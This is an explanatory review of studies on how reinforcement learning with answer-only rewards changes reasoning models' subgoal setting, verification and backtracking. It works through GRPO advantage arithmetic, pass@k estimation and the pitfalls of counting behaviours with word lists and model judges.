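# Emergent Subgoal Setting in Reasoning Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

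## The question and the ideas it needs

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers make them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a reward makes successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, not on the steps before it. Even so, as training goes on, the working comes to contain intermediate targets, checks and abandoned attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches the model to work this way or only makes it do more often what it had already picked up from the text it learned from earlier.

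A small arithmetic puzzle called Countdown shows what is at issue. The player gets some numbers and a target, and must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Here is an invented example of the working a reasoning model might write, with a label after each sentence of interest:

> The last step could be multiplying by 4, since 32 = 8 × 4 *(backward chaining)*. So first I need to make 8 out of 25, 30 and 3 *(subgoal setting)*. 25 + 3 = 28, and 30 − 28 = 2, which is not 8 *(verification)*. Adding 25 and 3 doesn't work, so I'll start from 30 − 25 instead *(backtracking)*. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32.

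The four labels come from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Subgoal setting means stating an intermediate result to aim for. Verification means checking an intermediate or final result against the problem. Backtracking means explicitly abandoning an approach and trying another. Backward chaining means working from the desired result back to the given facts.

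These are all features of the text. A model that writes only "30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32" has solved the puzzle in three parts but stated no subgoal, so its subgoal count is zero. The categories can also overlap. In the invented trace, the subgoal exists only because of the backward chaining just before it. A subgoal can also be set while working forwards, as when a student proposes to isolate x in one equation and then substitute it into another.

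### Training on the outcome alone

Training of this kind can start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. Lambert (2026) lists three methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*: supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. The dispute about subgoals concerns reinforcement learning.

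*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the case that set off much of the discussion. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked reasoning examples, which researchers call zero RL. For each question the model produced 16 rollouts, or complete sampled responses, each consisting of a reasoning trace (the text between the question and the final answer) followed by the answer. A program assigned the reward by comparing the answer with the known solution, or by running test cases if the question asked for code. A format reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6%.

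Those percentages are pass@1 scores, the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula that *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses. If p is 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@64 is about 47% and pass@256 is about 92%. If training then raises p to 50%, pass@1 rises fiftyfold, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to practically 100%, because the untrained model could already find the answer given enough attempts. This is why pass@k has become so prominent in the argument over what reinforcement learning adds.

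In practice p is unknown, and checking whether any of k sampled responses is correct gives only a noisy estimate of pass@k. The 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, introduced a better estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes. One samples n responses, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 of 8 responses are correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%.

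Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that when k is large, sampling will eventually produce correct answers by accident on tasks with few possible answers. In Countdown, for example, four numbers allow 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, and for the puzzle above at least 16 of them equal 32 (most are trivial rewritings of the same solution). Blind guessing therefore succeeds at least once in 480 tries on average, and its pass@1024 is at least 88%. A high score reached this way would not be evidence that the base model can reason its way to the answer, so Qu recommends also reading a sample of the successful traces.

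### How a behaviour spreads without a reward of its own

It may seem puzzling that a reward for correct answers could have any effect on whether a model states subgoals. The algorithm DeepSeek-AI used, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, makes the mechanism easy to see. It converts the reward of each rollout into an advantage by comparing it with the other rollouts for the same question:

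A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the whole rollout, including its subgoals, checks and mistakes, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The format reward no longer affects the advantage once every rollout in the group has the right format, because adding the same amount to every reward changes neither the numerator nor the denominator.

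Suppose a model produces 8 rollouts for one Countdown puzzle, 3 correct (reward 1) and 5 wrong (reward 0), and that 2 of the correct rollouts and 1 of the wrong ones state a subgoal. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77.

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage of each | Sum |
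|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a stated subgoal | 2 | +1.29 | +2.58 |
| Wrong, with a stated subgoal | 1 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Correct, without one | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Wrong, without one | 4 | −0.77 | −3.10 |

The three rollouts that state a subgoal have advantages summing to about +1.8, and the five that do not have advantages summing to about −1.8. The update therefore favours stating a subgoal, even though no one asked for subgoals and no program checked for them. In the next round, a somewhat larger share of rollouts will state one, and that share will keep growing if those rollouts keep succeeding more often than the rest.

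Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule. Let a group have G rollouts, of which n are correct. Let k⁺ be the number of correct rollouts that contain some behaviour, and k⁻ the number of wrong ones that contain it. With rewards of 0 and 1 the mean is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. Substituting these into the formula for the advantage gives √((G − n)/n) for each correct rollout and −√(n/(G − n)) for each wrong one. Adding up the advantages of all the rollouts that contain the behaviour gives

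k⁺ √((G − n)/n) − k⁻ √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × ( k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) )

The factor in front is never negative, so the sign depends only on the bracket, which is the behaviour's share among correct rollouts minus its share among wrong ones. In the example this is √15 × (2/3 − 1/5), or 1.81 again. The derivation leaves out parts of the real algorithm (a cap on the size of each update, a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and differences between individual tokens). Abdulsalam and colleagues offer it as an argument about direction only, which is most of what we need here.

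If every rollout in a group is correct, or every one is wrong, the rule gives no push because there is no contrast between rollouts. A model therefore learns nothing directly from problems it never solves. A behaviour that appears in every rollout also gets no push, however useful it is. Because the rule depends on correlation, a subgoal that doesn't help solve the problem will spread just as readily as one that does, provided it tends to appear alongside correct answers.

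GRPO reinforces a phrase only when it appears in a larger share of the correct rollouts than of the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, can't make this comparison because it discards the wrong responses and trains the model to imitate its own correct ones. Suppose an empty phrase occurs in 2 of the 3 correct rollouts and 4 of the 5 wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the phrase along with everything else in those two correct responses. Under GRPO, the phrase's advantages sum to about −0.5, so the update discourages it.

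More importantly, the rule gives no push to a behaviour that appears in no rollout, because k⁺ and k⁻ are then both zero. Gandhi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts. This is perhaps slightly too strong, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update that favours one habit may make a related one more likely. But the related behaviour still has to appear in a rollout before the reward can act on it.

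The arithmetic is the same whether or not the behaviour is wanted. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for the same general problem of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, with misaligned traits as the main concern.

### Three answers to whether training taught it

The dispute is usually over whether reinforcement learning brings out abilities latent since pretraining or adds new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both camps and sides with the second, arguing that training on solvable sub-tasks can build reasoning paths the base model lacked. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls the question contested but favors the first view, because steering a small set of internal features, mostly related to formatting, recovered around 80% of the gain from training. Part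 of the difficulty is that "new" covers two different cases.

A behaviour is *elicited* if the base model already produces it at a measurable rate and training makes it more frequent. It is *composed* if the base model almost never produces it but has the parts, which training puts together. It has *no precursor* if the base model has neither the whole behaviour nor its parts.

None of these definitions can rest on strict impossibility. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a language model gives some nonzero probability to a vast range of texts, so hardly anything is strictly absent from a base model. They ask instead what the model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. The budget then becomes part of the claim. If 1,024 samples contain no instance of a behaviour, its true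 rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had a much larger sampling budget, about 5.3 million rollouts (512 per step for 10,400 steps). A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would probably have appeared a handful of times in that run, while one with a probability of one in a trillion almost certainly would not have appeared.

Evidence for elicitation comes from sampling the base model repeatedly, before any reinforcement learning, and finding traces that state subgoals and go on to succeed. Qu adds a second sign, which is that training raises scores a lot at small k but comparatively little at large k. A sudden or dramatic change during training is not evidence against elicitation, as Li and Liu's analysis shows. They consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. At the optimum, training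 has multiplied the odds of one response against another by e^(difference in reward / β). If the difference is 1 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A solution that the base model wrote once for every thousand instances of a lower-reward alternative would then outnumber that alternative 22 to 1, and it would seem to have come from nowhere to anyone who had looked at only a few samples before training.

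Li and Liu take a strong penalty to mean that training mostly reweights what the base model could already do. That inference is reasonable, but not every run uses a strong penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a penalty coefficient of only 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty can have done little to keep that model near its starting point.

Showing composition requires more evidence. The complete procedure must stay out of the base model's reach even with many samples, the base model must be able to carry out each part when given it as a separate task, and the complete procedure must appear within a few samples after training. For Countdown, one might ask the base model to split 32 into factors, to make 8 out of 25, 30 and 3, and to check whether a given expression equals 32. If it does all of this reliably but never combines the operations unprompted, it is composition-limited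 in Qu's terms. Success after training should then appear at large k as well as at small k. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue for composition based on a small model trained on an artificial rewriting language, where reinforcement learning built multi-step shortcuts out of single steps. They explicitly reject the idea that reinforcement learning creates something from nothing.

To support the claim of no precursor, researchers would have to show that the base model fails on the parts as well as the whole, and that reinforcement learning on final answers alone still produces the behaviour. Qu calls this starting point acquisition-limited and expects such training to struggle there, because there are few successes to reward and the model cannot reliably execute the parts. The claim is also the hardest to establish, because a model may fail a test of some part only because the test was bad, and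 unless researchers know what was in the pretraining data, they can hardly rule out that the data included that part.

The answer may also depend on what counts as subgoal setting. The sentence "first I need to make 8" is short and ordinary, and it would be surprising if a base model trained on any mathematics never produced one like it. Stating a subgoal, working towards it, noticing that it has failed and choosing a better one is a longer procedure. Training could elicit the phrase but compose the procedure, so a study that counts phrases will not settle the question about procedures.

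### What "without being taught" can mean

*DeepSeek-R1* states that "we do not explicitly teach the model how to reason". This is true in the sense that, during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, nobody labelled steps as good or bad or supplied worked solutions to imitate. The prompt included an instruction to think about the reasoning process before answering, and the format reward enforced that layout, but neither prescribed breaking a problem into parts.

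During pretraining, however, the model had already seen textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers in which people solve problems step by step and say what they are about to do. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, OpenWebMath and FineMath. They found them, though backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. This is unsurprising, since people tend to publish the solution that worked and leave out the ones that did not. They have much less reason to leave out their subgoals, and "we first show that" is a standard way to begin a proof. The case for prior exposure may well be stronger for subgoal setting than for backtracking, so evidence that training taught a model to backtrack would not necessarily show that it also taught the model to set subgoals.

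Exposure can also be more deliberate. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses selected data that often include worked reasoning. Qu thinks the purpose of this stage should be to prepare a model for the reinforcement learning that follows. A model that has been through mid-training is still usually called a base model. If it starts to set subgoals when rewarded for correct answers, no one taught it to do so during reinforcement learning, but someone may well have chosen the examples it learned from.

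## Counting subgoals, checks and backtracking as training proceeds

A model's reasoning traces change during reinforcement learning, regardless of its earlier training data. Some researchers measure the changes by counting particular words, while others use a second language model to label what each trace contains. The two methods can give quite different results for the same training run, and only labelling provides much information about subgoals.

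### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the word "wait"

The founding observation dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company made the model by training DeepSeek-V3-Base for 10,400 steps (1.6 passes through the problems). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company kept advice about content out of the prompt to observe the model's "natural progression".

The trained model scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, and 86.7% when the company took the model's most common answer over several attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy at the easier levels quickly reached 90% or more, while accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. Responses lengthened steadily over the same period, from hundreds of tokens (words and word fragments) to thousands.

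The best-known passage from the run comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was solving for the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, rearranged, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Its output then proposed re-evaluating the problem step by step and returned to the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an aha moment for the researchers too. The new attempt also began by squaring both sides, and the published extract ends before the two attempts diverge, so it doesn't show whether the interruption helped. The clearest subgoal in the extract comes earlier, when the model rearranges the equation "to isolate the inner square root term".

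To measure the trend, DeepSeek-AI had three experts list ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The company does not mention adjusting for length, and a model whose responses became six times longer with no change of style would use these words about six times as often. The count therefore cannot distinguish more frequent reflection from longer responses. It also misses subgoals, because none of the ten words marks one.

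The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI takes this to mean that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But at about step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum response length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

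A higher length limit leaves room for more uses of every word, including "wait". It probably also changed which responses earned a reward. A response that hits the limit before reaching its final answer gets no credit for accuracy, and a model that keeps interrupting its reasoning will hit the limit more often. Once the limit doubled, some of those long responses could finish, and GRPO could reinforce them, including their uses of "wait". The occasional uses before step 7,000 came before the limit changed, so the training itself does seem to have produced them. The cause of the surge is much harder to determine. Counting uses of "wait" per thousand tokens would help separate the surge from the effect of the new limit, but a second run that kept the old limit throughout would be better.

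### Ten base models in SimpleRL-Zoo

DeepSeek-AI's counts come from one very large model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten smaller base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 8,000 school and competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format.

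The researchers tested the models on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, at intervals during training and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the useful behaviours in each response. They took their categories of behaviour from Gandhi and colleagues but replaced backward chaining, which they considered irrelevant to these problems, with enumeration (working through every case). They then measured the share of responses that contained each behaviour.

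Zeng and colleagues found that subgoal setting rose most in the smallest models. Its share grew four- to fivefold in Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B but changed little in models that already reasoned in steps. In Mistral-Small-24B, by contrast, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. Verification and enumeration increased roughly three to four times in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B often showed these behaviours from the start and barely changed. Tracking only backtracking and verification would have missed the main change in the two smallest Qwen models.

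Response length was a poor guide to how often the models set subgoals, checked their work or backtracked. Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, but self-reflection did not become more frequent in most of the Qwen-2.5 models. Mistral-7B-v0.1 often reached the length limit, and the researchers found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its output.

The rise in subgoal setting in the small Qwen models is the most relevant result here, but it has at least two possible explanations. Training may have led the models to organise their solutions differently, or it may have led them to write solutions at all. Qwen-2.5-0.5B answered only 2.8% of the OlympiadBench problems correctly before training and 8.9% after. Zeng and colleagues print several responses from another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, that show how little an untrained model may attempt. Asked for the angle between two lines,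 it replied that it did not know what "the set of points" meant. If the small Qwen models often failed to attempt a solution in this way before training, some of the fourfold increase in subgoal setting would simply reflect more attempts. Counting subgoals only among genuine attempts would distinguish the two explanations.

This objection is weaker for Mistral-Small-24B. The base model already solved 43.6% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, so it must have been writing real solutions, apparently without checking them.

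Zeng and colleagues say that reflection emerged "from scratch" in Mistral-Small-24B, but a count can't establish this, because backtracking may have been rare in the base model rather than absent. One pass through the 8,000 training problems, at eight rollouts each, produces 64,000 rollouts, which gives GRPO many chances to reinforce even a rare behaviour. A count near zero at the start is therefore compatible with elicitation of a behaviour the base model already had.

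### What word lists and judges get wrong

Zeng and colleagues chose a language-model judge because they distrusted word lists, and they compared the two methods on DeepSeek-Math-7B. The words on their list ("recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however") stayed rare throughout training, while the behaviours that GPT-4o labelled became markedly more frequent. The researchers read the labelled responses and found checks and changes of direction that used none of the listed words.

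Their examples show that the labels also need careful interpretation. In one problem, three consecutive multiples of 3 have average a, and four consecutive multiples of 4 have average a + 27. The smallest and largest of the seven numbers average 42, and the task is to find a. The trained model correctly derives a = 27, but an algebra mistake gives it the wrong multiples of 4. It checks whether the smallest and largest numbers average 42, gets 23, and writes "Let's try again". It then averages a different pair, gets 27, notes that this equals a, and stops.

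"Backtracking" is a fair label for that text, but the second attempt didn't fix anything. Its result still wasn't 42, and the correct answer had come from the work before the check. The researchers present the response as one that the word list misses, although it contains "try again", which is on the list.

Another example is the trained model's answer to the question about the angle between two lines, which Zeng and colleagues label as implicit verification. The model finds a direction vector for each line, computes their dot product and lengths, and concludes that the angle is 90 degrees. However, it computes each quantity once and checks none of them. The response does contain a subgoal, "Let's find the direction vector of this line", which the model states and then carries out. The judge's instructions may partly explain such labels, since they tell GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize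 beneficial behaviors".

Word lists also produce false positives. *ExpRL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning during mid-training, warns its judge about several: "wait" in the text of the problem, "actually" as filler, and "check whether f is injective", which is an ordinary step forward. The right words also depend on the subject. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds "edge case" and "dry run" for programming and "dimensional analysis" for science. In that study, which concerns supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, more checking words did not mean higher accuracy. After 20 steps, the normalised frequency of checking words in correct responses had risen from 3.33 to 10.81, while accuracy on a programming benchmark had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%.

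In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well a model judge agrees with people about backtracking. Two annotators labelled 60 traces between them, and the researchers compared these labels with those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.71 for whether a trace backtracked at all but only 0.23 for the exact number of times. Counting is difficult partly because the concept is ambiguous. Roytburg and colleagues point out that four suggested approaches in a row could be four instances of backtracking, one, or none.

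Judges are more dependable for comparing models than for labelling single traces. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced their judge with a majority vote of three Gemini models, the ranking of 12 reasoning models by backtracking hardly changed. Averaging over thousands of traces tends to cancel random mistakes, but it would not remove a bias that all the judges share. An obvious possible source of such bias is the instruction to look for "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", which makes the judge work partly like a flexible word list.

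These results favour measures like that of Zeng and colleagues, which record only whether a behaviour occurs in a response, but they do not validate that study's subgoal labels. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) also used a judge to count subgoals, but they report agreement with a human rater (an average intraclass correlation of 0.756) only for conversational behaviours, such as posing and answering a question, and for social roles.

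Stock phrases may be especially easy to mistake for subgoal setting. The judge's instructions in *SimpleRL-Zoo* illustrate subgoal setting with "To solve this, we first need to...", but a model can write that before any step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's famous response begins similarly, with "let's start by squaring both" sides, which names an operation but no result to aim for. In the Countdown example, by contrast, the model writes "first I need to make 8", tries to make 8, can tell whether it has succeeded, and then uses the 8. A judge that looks only for the phrasing will count both sentences. To distinguish them, it would have to follow the trace and check whether the model pursued the stated result and used it.

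An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that making a model's style more conversational can also raise its subgoal count. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". On Countdown problems, the judge then found on average 0.62 more subgoals and 5.8 more checks per trace. Accuracy also doubled, from 27.1% to 54.8%, so the change affected more than style.

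### Subgoal counts in newer models

The most detailed recent figures come from Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. The starting model had already learned from explicit reasoning traces, so this was not zero RL. The reward included a penalty for responses close to the length limit.

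The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 divide traces on the 30 AIME 2025 problems into steps and give each step one label. Their definition of subgoal setting is stricter than *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s because it requires the reasoning model to state an intermediate target before working on it. Computing an intermediate result alone does not count. The instructions still give "let's start by..." as a cue, so the problem of phrasing remains.

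Non-productive steps, which repeat earlier results or add only filler, became much rarer after training. That alone would raise the share of the other steps, so the last two columns below show shares recalculated without the non-productive steps.

| Type of step | Before RL | After RL | Before, productive steps only | After, productive steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
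| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Backward chaining | about 0% | 1.0% | about 0% | 1.2% |
| Non-productive | 21.4% | 14.2% | – | – |

This correction removes about half of the small rise in backtracking but almost none of the rise in subgoal setting, which still reaches more than two and a half times its original share. Longer responses cannot explain the rise in subgoal setting either, because the average response shrank from 16,600 tokens to 11,300 while the number of steps stayed about the same. The rise is therefore better evidence that the model's reasoning changed than DeepSeek-AI's word counts are, though stated subgoals remained rare, at about one step in 70.

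These percentages are not comparable with those in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. If a 100-step trace contains one subgoal, Pardinas and colleagues count it as 1%, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* counts the whole trace as positive. Allowing only one label per step may also hide some subgoals. If a model works back from the target and names a subgoal in the same step, as in the Countdown example, the judge has to choose between the two labels.

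Pardinas and colleagues say that their figures do not establish a causal mechanism. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 73.3% to 78.3% over the same training. The extra subgoals may have contributed to this rise, but they could equally be a by-product of whatever else improved. To find out, researchers would have to add or remove the behaviour and measure the effect on accuracy.

In other recent models, accuracy has improved greatly with little change in these behaviours. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, applied the labelling method of *SimpleRL-Zoo* to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with thinking mode turned off. Under standard GRPO, both models' accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 20% to about 40%, but the researchers describe the growth of all four behaviours, including subgoal setting, as slow and limited. The behaviours spread much faster under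 their own method, which begins by training on wrong responses with the question removed from the update. How fast subgoal setting spreads therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the starting model.

The total count of a behaviour can also stay flat while the behaviour shifts from some problems to others. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares a small reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning, on 80 physics problems with 100 attempts at each. Average length was almost identical (7,148 tokens before, 7,136 after), and so was the overall frequency of backtracking. But the trained model backtracked more on problems it could solve and less on the rest. The study did not count subgoals in this comparison, but a flat subgoal total could hide the same kind of shift.

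## Separating planning phrases from calculation in the trace

Counting one behaviour at a time shows little about how a model organises a whole solution. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified every token of a trace as planning or execution and tracked both kinds through training. They concluded that models first become reliable at routine steps and then improve mainly by planning better. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

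### Finding the planning phrases

People can usually recognise planning by what a phrase does. "Let's try a different approach" redirects a solution, while "so we add 5 to both sides" carries out a step. To find phrases of the first kind without labelling them by hand, Wang and colleagues assumed that planning language recurs across many solutions but appears sparingly in each. Their procedure has three steps:

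1. Take every run of three to five words from a large collection of correct solutions, represent the meaning of each run as a vector, and group runs with similar vectors into clusters.
2. For each cluster, find the share of solutions that contain at least one of its phrases.
3. Keep the clusters in the top 20% by that share.

A token counts as planning if it falls inside one of the surviving phrases and as execution otherwise. Execution therefore includes formatting and ordinary prose as well as arithmetic. None of the three steps checks that a phrase appears only rarely within a solution.

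The published list is looser than the procedure suggests. It includes some good markers of subgoals, such as "need to find", "goal is to" and "so the question becomes". It also includes "the problem states", which only introduces a restatement of the question, and single words such as "but", "so", "since" and "wait", despite the three-word minimum. Applied literally to the invented Countdown trace, the list would mark "since", "so" and "need to" as planning, but "make 8", the actual subgoal, as execution.

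Starting from correct solutions is also a problem because a phrase can be common in them without being useful. In *STRIDE* (2026), many of the reasoning words at which a model was most uncertain appeared about equally often in correct and wrong traces. Wang and colleagues found that removing a random 30% of their phrases barely changed the curves, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases. But a random cut keeps roughly the same proportion of useful and useless phrases.

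### Two kinds of entropy

The study uses three main measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. *Relative perplexity* is the current perplexity divided by the perplexity at the start of training, so a fall from 2 to 1.2 gives a relative perplexity of 0.6.

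*Token entropy* is −Σ p log p over the model's probabilities for the next token, averaged over positions. It is high where many continuations are plausible. *Semantic entropy* uses the same formula, but p is each planning phrase's share of all the planning phrases in the traces.

Suppose a set of traces contains 100 planning phrases both before and after training:

| Planning phrase | Before | After |
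|---|---|---|
| "first need to" | 85 | 40 |
| "let's double-check" | 5 | 20 |
| "let's try a different angle" | 5 | 20 |
| "we can conclude" | 5 | 20 |
| **Semantic entropy** | **0.85 bits** | **1.92 bits** |

Suppose also that 90% of tokens are execution tokens, whose average entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.2 bits, while the average entropy of planning tokens stays at 1.5 bits. Overall token entropy then falls by about half, from 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.69 bits to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.33 bits, even though semantic entropy has more than doubled.

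The two measures can diverge even without this imbalance in numbers, because token entropy takes the preceding text into account and semantic entropy does not. If a model opens every trace with "first need to", follows every calculation with "let's double-check" and always finishes with "we can conclude", its semantic entropy is high, but the token entropy of these phrases is low because the preceding text makes each one completely predictable.

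Wang and colleagues argue that developers who see token entropy collapse may wrongly think that exploration has stopped. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) supports the general point, since one of the most accurate training methods it compared finished with one of the lowest token entropies.

### The two phases

In the first phase of training, the relative perplexity of execution tokens drops sharply and then levels off. Wang and colleagues think the model is consolidating its routine skills during this phase. In the second phase, semantic entropy rises along with accuracy and response length, while the variety of steps that follow a given planning phrase stays about the same. The researchers take this to mean that the model is finding new ways to combine its skills rather than new ways to calculate.

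At most three of the eight models that the researchers tracked went through both phases in full. Four had a short first phase or none: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B and two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and MiMO-VL-Instruct. A fifth, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, consolidated its routine steps but never moved on to more varied planning, and its accuracy stagnated and eventually fell.

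Wang and colleagues say the first phase is missing because strong models already have the basic skills, or because the training data were easy to learn. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because whether or not a first phase appears, the result can be explained by assuming the model lacked or had the skills. Measuring each model's accuracy at arithmetic and algebra before training would test this independently.

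Other studies offer some support for the order of events. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the symbolic parts of traces, such as equations and definitions, become more standardised during training. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' study and a second one for a two-stage pattern in which models learn separate skills quickly and the planning that links them slowly. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar order in their artificial language, where single steps strengthened before multi-step procedures formed.

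However, perplexity measures confidence, and a model can become confident in bad arithmetic. The models' mistakes provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the main cause of each failed response, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors in every model they show. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors, which include calculation mistakes, did not fall at all. This does not fit well with a theory in which calculation improves first. The researchers suggest that calculation may have improved without producing more correct answers because the plans were still wrong. That could be so, but then falling perplexity is the main evidence for the first phase in that model.

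### More varied phrases or more varied plans?

Semantic entropy measures only how evenly a model spreads its use of the listed phrases. A rise therefore need not mean that the model is "actively expanding its repertoire of strategic plans", as Wang and colleagues interpret it. If each phrase counts separately, a model that goes from always writing "let me verify" to alternating it with "let's double-check" raises its semantic entropy without changing its plans.

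In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied solutions differ in approach or only in wording. They had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions to the same problem by approach, treating two as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint. Its judgments matched human reference labels on 85% of pairs. Among 16 correct solutions, the average number of approaches fell under GRPO from 2.30 to 1.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 for Qwen2.5-7B, which Wang and colleagues also studied. They also examined a training method that explicitly rewards varied text, and found that about 81% of the variety gained during training came from greater differences between solutions that took the same approach.

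Counting only correct solutions can miss plans that the model tried without success. *DyJR* (2026) also counts coherent but wrong attempts. A judge examined 16 responses to each of 50 problems and still found fewer distinct strategies after GRPO than in the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

A program can list every solution to a Countdown problem, so identifying the approaches doesn't require a judge. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) groups solutions by their opening move, meaning the first number and the first operation. In one series of GRPO checkpoints, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9% while the entropy of opening moves among valid solutions fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms). A second model, trained with a different algorithm called PPO, had largely stopped using some openings but could still carry out solutions that began with them.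 It completed a solution through those openings 1.8% of the time unaided and 21.2% of the time when given only a start such as "Let me try: 4 *".

These results are compatible with the semantic entropy curves, because Lee and colleagues and Zhou and Li compared different attempts at the same problem, whereas semantic entropy pools the phrases from many traces. A model that settles on one elaborate routine, with a plan, a check and a restart in every trace, would score high on semantic entropy and low on the number of approaches. The phrases may well have become more varied in Wang and colleagues' runs, but that doesn't show that the models had a wider choice of plans. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) go further in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, arguing that GRPO and similar methods concentrate on a single strategy per problem until accuracy collapses.

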